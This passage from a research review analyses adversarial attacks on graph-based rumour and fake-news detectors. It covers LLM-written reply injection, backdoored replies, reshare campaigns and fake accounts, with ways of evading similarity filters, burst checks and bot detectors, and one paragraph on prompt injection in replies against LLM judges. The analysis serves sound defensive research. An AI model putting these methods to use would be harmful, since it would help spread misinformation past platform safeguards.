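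The evolutionary attack GraphTextack avoids the problem in another way. Ma and colleagues choose a class and draw a vector for their fake nodes from the existing nodes of that class. They don't write any text, but the vector comes from real text. An attacker could do the same against a rumour detector by reusing replies from threads about true posts, since those replies already have text written by a person. The choice of class is essential. The random-features version of IBAttack also borrowed existing vectors, but it took them from the thread under attack and almost never succeeded.

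Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Koren, Underwood and co-authors, who found that real user comments borrowed from other discussions can mislead fake news detectors if the attacker selects them well. The language model therefore seems less essential to the attack. Its advantage is that its replies can refer to the particular claim, unlike borrowed comments.

### Detectors built on language models

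Some newer detectors use a language model only to encode the messages, which a GNN then processes. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) proposes combining language models and graph learning more closely. Its framework adds an artificial node to the reply tree, links it to some of the replies, and treats classification as predicting a further link. Other newer detectors use a language model to classify the post directly.

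Some evidence from actual rumour threads applies to the first type, if GARD still used BERT, a small language model by current standards, in the re-run. HMIA-LLM flipped GARD's verdict on between 41% and 49% of rumours on Twitter. On Weibo it flipped 43% with GARD as its own surrogate and at most 7% with another model as the surrogate. Encoding meaning instead of vocabulary may therefore make a detector harder to attack through a different model, but this protection is much weaker against an attacker who can use the same encoding.

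Ma and colleagues tested GraphTextack on two kinds of GNN that use features from larger language model encoders, one of them a general-purpose model called One-for-All. They also tried older attacks that alter words or characters in the existing texts. Even when these changed the text of every node, the best of them lowered One-for-All's accuracy by 0 to 8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. GraphTextack's fake nodes lowered it by 9 to 30 points with a budget of 5%, the largest they tried. So the encoders seem fairly robust to altered wording, but the GNN behind them is still vulnerable to extra neighbours.

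GraphTextack poisons the training data, so its figures don't measure the effect of an attack on a detector that has already been trained. The figures are also for classifying single nodes. A rumour detector combines a whole thread into one verdict, and a few fakes could have more or less effect on that verdict.

In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs*, Fan, Guo and colleagues (2026) also attack similar models, altering a graph's links and text together. They report stronger attacks than earlier methods across a range of datasets and models. Like Ma and colleagues, they argue that attacking only the links or only the text underestimates the danger. An outsider in a reply thread could make only the changes that add to the graph.

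*CogniDir* reports results on rumour data, but for a different kind of detector. Three language models of different sizes wrote comments that distort facts, confuse the logic of the discussion or play on emotions. The tests used Weibo16, Weibo20 and RumourEval-19, with six comments per article during training. On Weibo16, an attention-based detector from 2019 lost more than 18% of its F1 score, which combines the share of fake items a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. That detector treats the comments as a set, without the links between them, and contains no large language model.

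| Test | Rumour or news posts? | Reply trees? | Language model in the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMIA-LLM, re-run | yes, Twitter and Weibo | yes | BERT, in GARD's original design |
| Comments that distort, confuse or manipulate | yes, Weibo and RumourEval-19 | no, a set of comments | not in the detector that lost 18% |
| ATAG-LLM | no, Amazon products | no | BERT |
| GraphTextack | no, papers, encyclopaedia articles and products | no | yes, including larger encoders |

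Only the first of these tests injects replies into rumour trees, and its language model is an encoder from 2018. The tests with larger encoders make it likely that newer graph-based rumour detectors are vulnerable too, but they don't show how many verdicts 50 replies would flip.

If a language model gives the verdict itself, most of the rationale for HMIA-LLM's method disappears. The model doesn't average feature vectors, so there is no obvious reason for a dissimilar reply to change its verdict. Link counts matter only if they affect which messages the model reads. Fifty irrelevant replies might have no effect, or they might crowd out the genuine denials if the model reads only part of a long thread. An argument about the claim seems more likely to change the verdict, which would make the comments written for *CogniDir* a better starting point than replies that only avoid the post's wording.

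A detector built on a language model also has a weakness that a GNN lacks. Wei and colleagues point out that a language model used as a judge receives its instructions and the untrusted content as one stretch of text. An attacker can therefore put instructions into the content, and some short phrases distort the judgements of several models. If the detector reads replies, anyone with an account can add such text under somebody else's post. Wei and colleagues count far fewer papers on language models as targets than on their use by attackers or defenders, although the number has risen recently. Most of the attacks they describe on such judges work through the claim or the retrieved evidence, so it is still largely unknown how much a judge would rely on the replies under a post.

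## Can fake reshares do the same?

A plain reshare has no text of its own, so its effect on a detector must come from the account that shares it. In the user-post sharing graph, that account's other shared posts are two links away from the story, so after two GNN layers the story's vector includes some information from those posts. A reshare from an account with a long record of sharing real news therefore makes a false story look more credible.

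Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways to exploit this. In a direct attack, an attacker-controlled account shares the target story. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the target then shares other posts, and the target gets no new shares.

To compare the two using simple averages, suppose each post's text is represented by one number, +1 if it is typical of fake news and −1 if it is typical of real news. Each account's score is the average of the numbers for the posts it has shared, and each post's score is the average of its sharers' scores. Real GNNs also use the account's own features and the post's own text. Suppose four accounts share a false story about tap water, whose text is +1, and have never shared anything else. Each account then scores +1, so the story does too.

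In a direct attack, an account that has shared 19 real posts also shares the story. The account's average becomes (1 − 19)/20 = −0.9, and the story's score falls to (4 − 0.9)/5 = 0.62. Five such accounts would bring it to −0.06. In an indirect attack, one of the original four accounts shares five real posts. Its average falls from +1 to (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67, and the story's score falls to 0.58. Once three of the four have done this, the score is −0.25. The indirect attack takes 15 shares instead of 5, but it doesn't need an account with a good record.

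Popular stories are much harder to shift. If the story had 100 original sharers, the direct attack would take 112 established accounts, and the indirect attack would take 61 of the original sharers and 305 new shares.

In a GCN, an account also has less influence on each story as it shares more of them. The link between account and story has weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ again includes each node's link to itself. An account that has shared only the tap water story has a weight of $1/\sqrt{2\cdot5}\approx0.32$, which drops to $1/\sqrt{7\cdot5}\approx0.17$ after five more shares. The indirect attack therefore reduces a suspicious sharer's influence on the story as well as making the sharer look less suspicious. The established account in the direct attack gets a weight of only $1/\sqrt{21\cdot6}\approx0.09$, so little of its good record carries over to the story.

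### Bots, cyborgs and crowd workers

Wang and colleagues give their attacker three types of account. Bots are automated, cyborgs are accounts that a person registered and a program partly runs, and crowd workers are people paid for each campaign.

| Type | Cost | Influence | Posts already shared | Accounts, Politifact | Accounts, Gossipcop | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | low | low | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
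| Cyborg | moderate | moderate | more than 10 | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Crowd worker | high | high | more than 20 | 20 | 100 | 5 |

In the experiments, all of these are ordinary users from the datasets, picked at random according to how much they had shared. The costs are only labels and don't enter the objective, so we can't tell from the results which type gives an attacker the most for their money.

The definition of crowd workers is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe them as users with more than 20 connections, "where 100% of them connect to real-news posts". If this means that crowd workers have shared only real news, they can't already have shared a target post that is false, so they can't carry out the indirect attack. Presumably it means that each has shared some real news.

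On Politifact, the budget is 100 + 150 + 100 = 350 new shares. There are 62 target posts, so if this one budget covers them all, as the objective implies, the attacker has fewer than six shares per target.

Each account type has its own policy for choosing shares, which the attacker trains with deep Q-learning. This method estimates the value $Q$ of a possible share, meaning the total reward the attacker can expect if they add it now and choose well afterwards. The values should satisfy

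$$Q(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $s_t$ is the current graph, $a_t$ the share added, $R$ the immediate reward and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. There are far too many combinations of graph and share to list, so a neural network estimates the values. A two-layer GraphSAGE model turns the account $u$ and the post $v$ into vectors, and the value of adding a share between them is

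$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\sigma(W^1\mathbf{h}_{u})\cdot\sigma(W^2\mathbf{h}_{v}).$$

Each policy chooses the share with the highest value, and a central controller combines the three types' choices in fixed proportions. When the budgets run out, the surrogate detector classifies the target, and this classification provides the reward for the next round of training.

### How well the indirect attack works

Wang and colleagues focus on indirect attacks because they expect real attackers to prefer the less obvious method. The table shows the success rate on fake news.

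| Attack | Politifact, GCN | Politifact, GAT | Politifact, GraphSAGE | Gossipcop, GCN | Gossipcop, GAT | Gossipcop, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Random new accounts | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Bots only | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Cyborgs only | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Crowd workers only | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
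| All three types | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

These rates count every target that the detector gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before. The GAT had an accuracy of 0.86 on Politifact. If it was equally accurate on fake and real posts, it already misclassified 14% of the fake ones, the same as its error rate after random shares. So random shares probably had no effect on the GAT, and the full attack added about 19 percentage points to its error rate. The GCN had a similar accuracy of 0.87, but random shares alone raised its error rate to 45%.

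Wang and colleagues attribute the GCN's weakness to the low breakdown point of its weighted average. The falling link weights in the example above may also contribute, since any new share changes them, no matter which post the account shares.

Some details make the rates hard to interpret. The random baselines share the target stories directly, whereas the learned attack is indirect, so they differ in more than whether the attack is learned. Wang and colleagues also describe no target detector apart from the surrogate, so the rates probably measure how well the attack fools the model it trained on. For the GAT on Politifact, they report a success rate of 0.33 on posts near the decision boundary and 0.18 on the others. The overall rate must lie between the two, but the main results also give 0.33, so that figure may cover only the posts near the boundary.

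The attack succeeds less often on stories with more shares. With ten crowd workers on Politifact, the success rate against the GCN is 0.30 for stories with fewer than 10 shares, 0.15 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.06 for those with 100 or more. The rates against the GAT are 0.16, 0.14 and 0.03. This fits the averaging example, but part of the fall may occur because the detectors make fewer mistakes on widely shared stories even without an attack. Wang and colleagues don't give the error rate for each group before the attack.

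They also compared direct and indirect attacks on stories with fewer than 10 shares, using accounts whose past shares were less than 20% fake news. Sharing the target directly raised success against the GAT by 82% on Politifact and 148% on Gossipcop, but lowered it against the GCN and GraphSAGE. The low weight of busy accounts could explain the result for the GCN, but not for GraphSAGE if that model used plain averages.

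### An earlier attack on a ranking

AdRumor-RL, the 2022 attack by Lyu and colleagues, had already used both kinds of share, but against a ranked list of suspicious posts. The attacker tries to reduce

$$J=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{w_i}{\log(r_i+1)},$$

where $r_i$ is the position of rumour $i$ in the list, $w_i$ is its influence and $Z$ scales the score to between 0 and 1. Only rumours near the top of the list count. Moving a rumour from first place to third halves its contribution, because log 4 is twice log 2.

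The detector's graph contains accounts, messages and comments. The attacker controls a random 20% of the authors, along with their messages, and adds 20 to 80 links between these authors and messages. To keep the search manageable, the attacker first picks a pair of communities (possibly the same one twice), then an account and a message within them. A linear formula ranks the options by features that a person can inspect, such as how suspicious a rumour looks and how many links the attacker has already added around it.

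These features matter because linking a rumour to a credible community makes the rumour look less suspicious and the community more suspicious. Any other rumours the attacker has in that community may then rise in the list.

| Dataset | Links added | $J$ before | Fall, random links | Fall, best simple rule | Fall, AdRumor-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 80 | 0.587 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.055 |
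| Twitter | 60 | 0.635 | 0.023 | 0.194 | 0.273 |
| PHEME | 60 | 0.451 | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.108 |

The score falls by 43% on Twitter but only 9% on Weibo. The simple rules pick a prominent rumour, then either link a well-behaved account to it or link its author to a non-rumour. These rules are equivalent to direct and indirect attacks, and they are about 70% as effective as the learned policy. An attacker who knows which rumours are influential could therefore get most of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

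Lyu and colleagues ran the attack on messages from the detector's own training set, so the results may not hold for new rumours. Learning the policy also took 1,000 practice rounds, with a reward after each added link. At 80 links per round, the attacker would need about 80,000 fresh rankings from the detector.

### Attacking without knowing the graph

Wang's and Lyu's attackers both know that shares become links between accounts and posts. GAFSI, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, does not assume this knowledge. Its attacker adds records of who shared what, from whom and with what text, and the platform turns them into whatever graph its detector uses.

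The attacker trains surrogates on two kinds of graph, a propagation tree and a user-post graph, and proceeds as follows:

1. The tree surrogate's gradient shows which account features push the story towards the wrong verdict. The attacker keeps the accounts that match these features best.
2. From these, the attacker repeatedly picks the account whose link to the story would raise the loss of the user-post surrogate fastest.
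3. Each chosen account makes one post. The tree surrogate's gradient determines whether it shares the story itself or somebody else's post about it.
4. The attacker fills each new post with text copied from an existing post, again using a gradient to choose among random candidates.

The budget equals the story's original number of sharers, so the attack can double that number. The table gives the proportion of fake stories that the detector misclassified before the attack, after random accounts shared them, and after GAFSI.

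| Detector | What it reads | Politifact: before | Random | GAFSI | Gossipcop: before | Random | GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | user-post graph | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| GAT | user-post graph | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| GraphSAGE | user-post graph | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| DECOR-GCN | stories linked by common sharers | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
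| UPFD-GCN | tree, with account histories | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| UPFD-GAT | tree, with account histories | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| BiGCN | tree, with message text | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

Not knowing the graph makes GAFSI less effective against some detectors. On Gossipcop, an older attack that concentrates on the user-post graph beat GAFSI by 0.77 to 0.57 against the GCN and by 0.40 to 0.23 against the GAT, though it scored only 0.08 against BiGCN. GAFSI's attacker also had an advantage, because its surrogates were apparently trained on the same data as the detectors.

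### Are propagation trees too hard to attack?

Wang and colleagues called propagation trees "infeasible for adversarial attacks". They argued that such an attack would need many accounts, risk detection by outlier checks, and give the attacker little to optimise.

GAFSI's results contradict the last point and show that there is a great deal to optimise. Doubling the number of sharers with random accounts barely changed any tree detector's error rate, while well-chosen accounts and text raised it to between 48% and 98%. The results fit the point about numbers better, since a story with 80 sharers gets up to 80 fake ones, each from a different account.

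How feasible the attack is depends largely on what a reshare adds to the tree. Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing the text of the injected posts against detectors that read text. On Politifact, BiGCN's error rate, apparently over fake and real stories together, was 0.12 before the attack. Empty posts raised it to 0.14, random existing text to 0.20 and carefully chosen text to 0.91. Wang and colleagues were therefore roughly right about plain reshares against a detector of this kind. (GAFSI's lead over the older attacks on BiGCN also owes a lot to this, because Zhu and colleagues gave those attacks empty posts.)

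In the UPFD trees, by contrast, each message's features come from its author's past posts, so even a reshare without text adds features to the tree. On Politifact, UPFD-GCN misclassified 79% of stories when all the fake posts shared the story directly, 37% when they shared random posts about it and 84% when the attacker chose the positions. Position had a much bigger effect here than the GCN arithmetic for replies suggested, but that arithmetic assumed two layers, no activation functions and a sum over the whole tree, and UPFD may differ in any of these.

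Replies further weaken the argument about numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' re-run of HMIA-LLM, up to 50 replies flipped BiGCN's verdict on an estimated 54% of Weibo rumours. One account could write all of those replies, but it can't usefully reshare the same post 50 times. The warning about outlier checks is harder to dismiss, because GAFSI's success rates were measured without such a check, and Zhu and colleagues leave a less noticeable version of the attack to future work.

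### Choosing the posts around the target

In an indirect attack, the attacker has to choose which other posts to share. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) proposes the SI2AF attack, which chooses these posts from the target's own community in the user-post graph.

To find communities, SI2AF minimises structural entropy, the number of bits needed to describe where a random walk along the links goes next. A community $\alpha$ inside a larger group $\alpha^-$ contributes

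$$-\frac{g_\alpha}{\mathcal{V}}\log_2\frac{\mathcal{V}_\alpha}{\mathcal{V}_{\alpha^-}},$$

where $g_\alpha$ is the total weight of the links that leave the community, $\mathcal{V}_\alpha$ adds up the link weights of its members, and $\mathcal{V}$ does so for the whole graph. For example, a community with a fifth of the total weight contributes 0.046 bits if $g_\alpha/\mathcal{V}$ is 2%, and 0.23 bits if it is 10%. Minimising the sum over all communities therefore favours groups with few links to the outside. Links weigh more when the account's past posts resemble the story, so a community reflects common subjects as well as common sharers.

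The attacker can then share the target, real news from its community, or other false stories from that community. The third option helps the policy learn, though it seems counterproductive. Rewards would be rare if they came only when the target's label flipped, so SI2AF also rewards the attacker when the detector misclassifies other false stories in the community.

With the same numbers of accounts as Wang and colleagues, SI2AF made GraphSAGE misclassify 44% of fake Politifact stories with fewer than 10 shares and 35% of those with 100 or more. The rate fell from 38% to 24% for Wang's attack and from 38% to 17% for GAFSI. Choosing posts by community seems to help most with popular stories, where a few extra sharers have little effect. A community that is too large makes the attack slightly less effective because it includes unrelated posts.

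Zeng and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.71% over the best earlier attack in each test. The differences between separate runs of the same attack are often much larger. Both they and Zhu and colleagues re-ran Wang's attack, with these success rates on fake news:

| Detector | Dataset | Original, 2023 | Zhu's re-run, 2024 | Zeng's re-run, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Politifact | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
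| GAT | Politifact | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| GraphSAGE | Politifact | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| GCN | Gossipcop | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GAT | Gossipcop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| GraphSAGE | Gossipcop | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The setups differ. Zhu and colleagues used their own budget and linked accounts directly to the target, and Zeng and colleagues also describe the attack as direct. Still, the GCN is by far the weakest detector on Politifact in the first two runs and the strongest in the third. The GAT resists well on Gossipcop in the first two runs but fails on 80% of stories in the third. A platform shouldn't choose a GAT over a GCN based on the original results, and an attacker who read them might pick the wrong target.

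### Account histories and new text

An attacker needs only suitable text to use a reply against a detector such as BiGCN, so a brand-new account is enough. A share in the user-post graph has to come from an account with a suitable history, which the attacker must buy or spend time building.

An account with a history of real posts also becomes less useful to an attacker as it shares more false stories. In the averaging example, an account with 19 real posts has an average of −1. After it shares five false stories, its average is (5 − 19)/24 = −0.58, so it helps each of them less. The account also links the five stories, so suspicion about one can spread to the rest. A reply in one thread has no such effect on another. However, an indirect attack leaves the target's own list of sharers unchanged, whereas every injected reply is visible under the post.

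What the attacker needs depends on the features the detector uses. BiGCN treats a plain reshare as an empty message, even if it comes from the most respected account on the platform. UPFD represents a reply only by its author's past posts, so the reply's wording makes no difference.

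## Are injected messages hard to notice?

Papers on injection attacks often call the added messages inconspicuous, unnoticeable or evasive, but seldom specify who or what is supposed to miss them. A fake reply could be detected in four ways: by a statistic computed on the graph, by a text filter, by a check on accounts and posting times, or by a person reading the thread. A reply that evades one of these may still be easy to detect with another.

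### The shape of the thread

Counting messages is unlikely to expose an attack, because genuine threads vary widely in size. The Weibo threads that Zhang and colleagues use have between 10 and 59,318 messages, so a thread that grows from 10 to 60 is still small.

The links can look ordinary too. HMIA-LLM usually attaches its replies directly to the source post and leaves them unanswered, which fits the pattern that Cui and Jia found in genuine threads. If 70% of the 815 responses in an average Weibo thread are direct, adding 50 direct replies raises the share to 72%. In a thread with nine replies, six of them direct, the same addition would raise the share from 67% to 95%. A platform that monitors this share might notice such an increase, although many small genuine threads probably contain only direct replies.

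IBAttack leaves a different trace, because each of its fake replies answers a separate message. In a thread of 100 messages, 20 fake replies would answer 20 messages, most of which would probably have had no reply otherwise. A platform could compare the number of answered messages with the usual number for threads of that size.

Jin and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They use "evasiveness" to mean the accuracy that the detector loses on unaltered threads after training on the attacker's data. Across five detectors and three datasets, the change ranged from a gain of 1.2 percentage points to a loss of 3.5. A small loss makes the platform less likely to suspect its training data, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice the added replies.

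### Two opposite ideas of a well-hidden reply

HMIA-LLM limits each reply's similarity to the source post to at most 0.35, because dissimilar content disturbs the detector. The prompt also requires the language model to stay on the same broad topic, which should keep the replies from looking completely out of place.

IBAttack has a minimum similarity instead of a maximum. Its feature generator pays a penalty for every injected reply $u$ that is too unlike the message $v$ it answers:

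$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_{(u,v)} \max\big(0,\; T-\mathrm{sim}(x_u,x_v)\big).$$

With a threshold of $T = 0.8$, for example, a reply with a similarity of 0.5 adds 0.3 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds nothing. Jin and colleagues chose this rule because most threads in Twitter15 and Twitter16 have very high internal similarity, so a dissimilar reply would stand out. They also credit the rule for the attack's success against EBGCN, which can give suspicious links less weight. Their main experiments don't include a version without the rule, so its contribution is uncertain.

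A simple filter shows how the two attacks differ. Suppose the platform uses plain word counts to compare every reply with the source post, "The tap water here is unsafe to drink", and ignores any reply with a similarity of 0.35 or less. Both injected replies below are invented, and the second only illustrates the kind of text that IBAttack's vectors might correspond to.

| Reply | Origin | Similarity to source post | Filter |
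|---|---|---|---|
| "Who says so?" | genuine | 0 | ignores it |
| "The water company denies it" | genuine | 0.32 | ignores it |
| "I live here, the water is safe to drink" | genuine | 0.71 | keeps it |
| "Council engineers test every supply daily" | injected, dissimilar | 0 | ignores it |
| "The tap water here is fine to drink" | injected, similar | 0.88 | keeps it |

If the filter and the attacker encode text in the same way, this filter removes every reply that HMIA-LLM could add. It misses the similar fake and removes two of the three genuine replies. One of the removed genuine replies questions the claim and the other reports a denial. Both kinds of reply help a detector recognise a rumour, so the filter could make the detector worse on threads that nobody has attacked.

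Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would keep the denial, but the attacker could then write replies with a similarity of 0.3. A language model encoding would give different similarity scores and might place "Who says so?" closer to the post, but some genuine replies will always be off topic.

In long threads, even a low false-alarm rate removes many genuine messages. If the filter removes 10% of the genuine messages in an average Weibo thread, it removes about 82 of them along with the attacker's 50, so more than 60% of the removed messages are genuine.

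Jin and colleagues show an average for each thread, so we can't tell from the high similarity in Twitter15 and Twitter16 how many false alarms to expect. A thread could average 0.9 even if one message in ten had no similarity at all. Reshares might also raise the average, because if the encoding gives them all the same text, or no text, they match one another perfectly however varied the replies are.

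IBAttack can probably work with replies that resemble ordinary ones partly because it is a backdoor attack, and the detector may have learned to react to small deviations.

### Filtering for homophily, and the attacker's answer

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, make a general case for filters of this kind. In their experiments, the attacker adds fake nodes to a large graph, such as a citation network, to change how a GNN classifies the existing nodes. The attacker adjusts each fake node's features in small steps along the gradient to strengthen the attack. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simplified GNN, the similarity between a fake node and its target never rises as the attacker does this. Stronger fakes therefore tend to be less similar to their targets, and a defender can weaken the attack by cutting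 links between dissimilar nodes.

However, the attacker can add homophily to the objective. Chen and colleagues call this the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO):

$$\min_{G'}\; -\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{atk}}}h_u.$$

$V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of fake nodes, and $h_u$ is the similarity between a fake node's features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. For a fake reply that nobody answers, $h_u$ is its similarity to the message it replies to. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker will give up for a better disguise. Suppose one reply raises the detector's loss to 2.0 with a similarity of 0.1, and another raises it to 1.5 with a similarity of 0.8. The attacker prefers the second once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

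The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the best model that filters by homophily. The attack is PGD (projected gradient descent), which follows the gradient and keeps the features within a permitted range. The last column gives the accuracy of a neural network that ignores links, so injected neighbours can't affect it.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD | PGD with HAO | Network without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
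| Cora, citations | 85.7 | 83.1 | 52.6 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer, citations | 74.9 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| Computers, products bought together | 93.2 | 84.9 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Arxiv, citations | 70.8 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 52.5 |

On Cora, the filter nearly cancels the effect of the plain attack, but the disguised version lowers the filtered model's performance by 33 percentage points, to below that of a model that doesn't use the graph. The effect is much smaller on Citeseer and Computers. Strengthening the disguise with a larger $\lambda$ also makes the attack slightly weaker against a GCN with no filter. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* likewise objects that injection attacks often sacrifice success against undefended models to get past certain defences.

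These results may not carry over to rumour threads. In a citation network, the classes are research subjects, so a fake that makes a paper look like it belongs to another subject will tend to use different words from that paper. Rumours and non-rumours can be about the same subject, and even a denial can reuse most of the claim's words. An attacker might therefore need to disguise injected messages less in a rumour thread than in Cora, and a homophily filter might catch fewer of them.

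A very cautious filter would also work poorly here. Chen and colleagues suggest that, in a graph with high homophily, it may be enough to cut links with a similarity of zero or below, because optimised fakes often end up with negative similarity. But word counts and TF-IDF weights are never negative, so the similarity between two messages can't be negative either, and the filter would cut only links between messages that share no words. It would remove "Who says so?", and an attacker could get past it by using the word "water".

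Attacks on hypergraphs, in which one link can join many nodes, differ in whether the injected nodes resemble the group they join. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperNear*, monitor how injected nodes change homophily and try to preserve it, which they say makes the attack harder to notice. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergraph Attacks via Injecting Homogeneous Nodes into Elite Hyperedges*, also claim that nodes are better concealed when they resemble the group. But He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Hypergraph Attack via Injecting Nodes into Pivotal Hyperedges*, made the injected nodes as different from the group as possible to improve the attack's effectiveness and its transfer to other models.

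ATAG-LLM, the attack on Amazon products by Lyu and colleagues, is designed to produce text that is unlike the target's but stays within its subject and category. They tested it against EGNNGuard, a GNN built to resist dissimilar neighbours. With five fakes among the fitness products, TDGIA, which optimises vectors freely, succeeded against 39% of targets on an ordinary GCN and 5% on EGNNGuard. ATAG-LLM's success rate rose from 73% on the GCN to 79% on EGNNGuard.

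Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that their fakes are harder to perceive. But RandLLM, which generates random text on the right subject with no attempt to make it hard to notice, improved even more, from 33% to 50%, perhaps because any readable text on the right subject is similar enough to get past EGNNGuard. EGNNGuard also has three layers and the GCN two, which could affect the rates. Counting the fake links EGNNGuard suppressed would be a more direct test.

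### Can a filter recognise machine-written replies?

A platform could also check how a reply is written. Fluency tests can catch garbled text, such as words with swapped letters, but are of little use against language models, which write fluently by default. A machine-text detector relies on subtler signs, such as unusually predictable word choices.

Short replies give a detector of machine-written text little evidence. Suppose that each word of a machine-written text makes machine authorship 1.05 times more likely relative to human authorship, and that the words count as independent evidence. Ten words then multiply the odds by about 1.6, which is too little to identify the author, while two hundred words multiply them by about 17,000. Real detectors are not this simple, but the example shows why a detector that works on articles might not work on replies.

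The platform could do better by judging replies together. Fifty ten-word replies contain 500 words, enough for very strong evidence under the same assumptions. In HMIA-LLM, one model writes all the replies from the same post and nearly the same instructions, so they may also resemble one another. But the platform must first suspect that the replies belong together before it can test them as a group, perhaps because they arrived at the same time or came from related accounts.

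Zhang and colleagues did not test HMIA-LLM against a machine-text detector or measure how similar its fake replies are to one another. Such a detector would miss an attacker who reuses comments that people wrote in other threads. It would also flag honest users who let a language model translate or polish their replies, so a positive result isn't proof of an attack.

### Fifty replies in an hour

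Zhang and colleagues claim that the attack stays inconspicuous, but they don't test this. If a thread with ten messages gains 50 replies within an hour, it becomes six times as long, even though 50 messages are a tiny share of all the posts on a large platform. The replies also arrive at about 150 times the usual rate, since the average Weibo thread in the paper's data gets about one message every three hours.

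The average overstates how strange the burst is, because real threads are much busier at some times than at others. A post may get hundreds of replies soon after a celebrity shares it, and a platform that treated every burst as an attack would keep flagging popular posts.

An attacker can also spread the fake messages out over time, as long as they still arrive before the detector classifies the thread. This removes the burst, but in a thread with ten genuine messages, 50 fakes still outnumber them five to one at any pace. The total is less noticeable only if the thread is long or the attacker injects fewer fakes.

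The accounts behind the replies provide further clues. One account that answers the same post 50 times is easy to spot. An attacker who uses 50 accounts must either reuse them for other rumours or replace them. If the same 50 accounts reply to 100 different rumours, each of the 1,225 possible pairs appears together 100 times, which would be extraordinary for unrelated accounts. If the attacker registers new accounts for each rumour, the platform finds 50 new accounts under a single post. Older accounts with separate histories would avoid both problems but cost more.

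Zhang and colleagues set conditions for the attacker, but none covers which accounts post the injected messages or when. Jin and colleagues restrict the features, number and position of the injected replies, but they also leave accounts and posting times unrestricted.

### Can a fake account pass as a person?

Some evidence on account checks comes from outside rumour detection. *My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) attacks GNNs that classify Twitter accounts as bots or humans. The attacker already runs one bot and creates a second account, linked to the bot or to one of its neighbours, to try to make the detector classify both accounts as human.

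The new account has no followers, no description and no posted text, and it can be at most 100 days old. The attacker uses a stand-in detector to help choose the account's other details, such as how many accounts it follows, within limits based on the dataset's users and what Twitter allows.

On Cresci-2015, a dataset of about 5,300 accounts, four detectors identified at most 0.06% of the new accounts as bots. The table gives the percentages for the newer and larger TwiBot-22, with standard deviations. R-GCN is a version of the GCN that distinguishes between types of link.

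| Target detector | New accounts identified as bots, R-GCN stand-in | New accounts identified as bots, GCN stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.7 ± 5.1 | 66.8 ± 36.8 |
| HGT | 5.4 ± 10.8 | 75.9 ± 32.6 |
| Simple-HGN | 7.4 ± 14.8 | 79.7 ± 32.2 |
| R-GCN | 12.9 ± 19.2 | 71.9 ± 35.7 |

The detectors miss most of the new accounts if the attacker uses the right stand-in model, but catch between two thirds and four fifths of them if the stand-in is a plain GCN. An attacker who doesn't know the platform's detector can't be sure in advance which result to expect.

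Results vary widely between runs, even where the average is low. For HGT and Simple-HGN, the standard deviation is exactly twice the average. If each figure summarises five runs, as the paper's description suggests, this happens when only one run catches any new accounts. Simple-HGN would then have caught about 37% of the new accounts in one run and none in the other four, which makes its 7% average less reassuring for an attacker.

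The experiment is also easier for the attacker than a reply campaign would be. Its silent accounts give the detectors no text to examine, unlike accounts that post replies. The attacker adds only one account per bot, so the detectors are never tested on 50 accounts that act together. A real platform may also have information that these datasets lack, such as which accounts share a device or a phone number.

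However, Wang, Nie and colleagues describe earlier work by Torusdağ and co-authors, who built their own bots and found that existing detection systems couldn't identify them. Account checks can therefore fail even against an attacker who doesn't optimise anything.

### What would a person notice?

Readers can notice clues that a similarity score misses, such as a reply that avoids the question, repeats a phrase from three other replies or claims local knowledge that its author can't have. But most readers look at only a few replies, and a suspicious reader helps the detector only by reporting the reply or challenging it in the thread.

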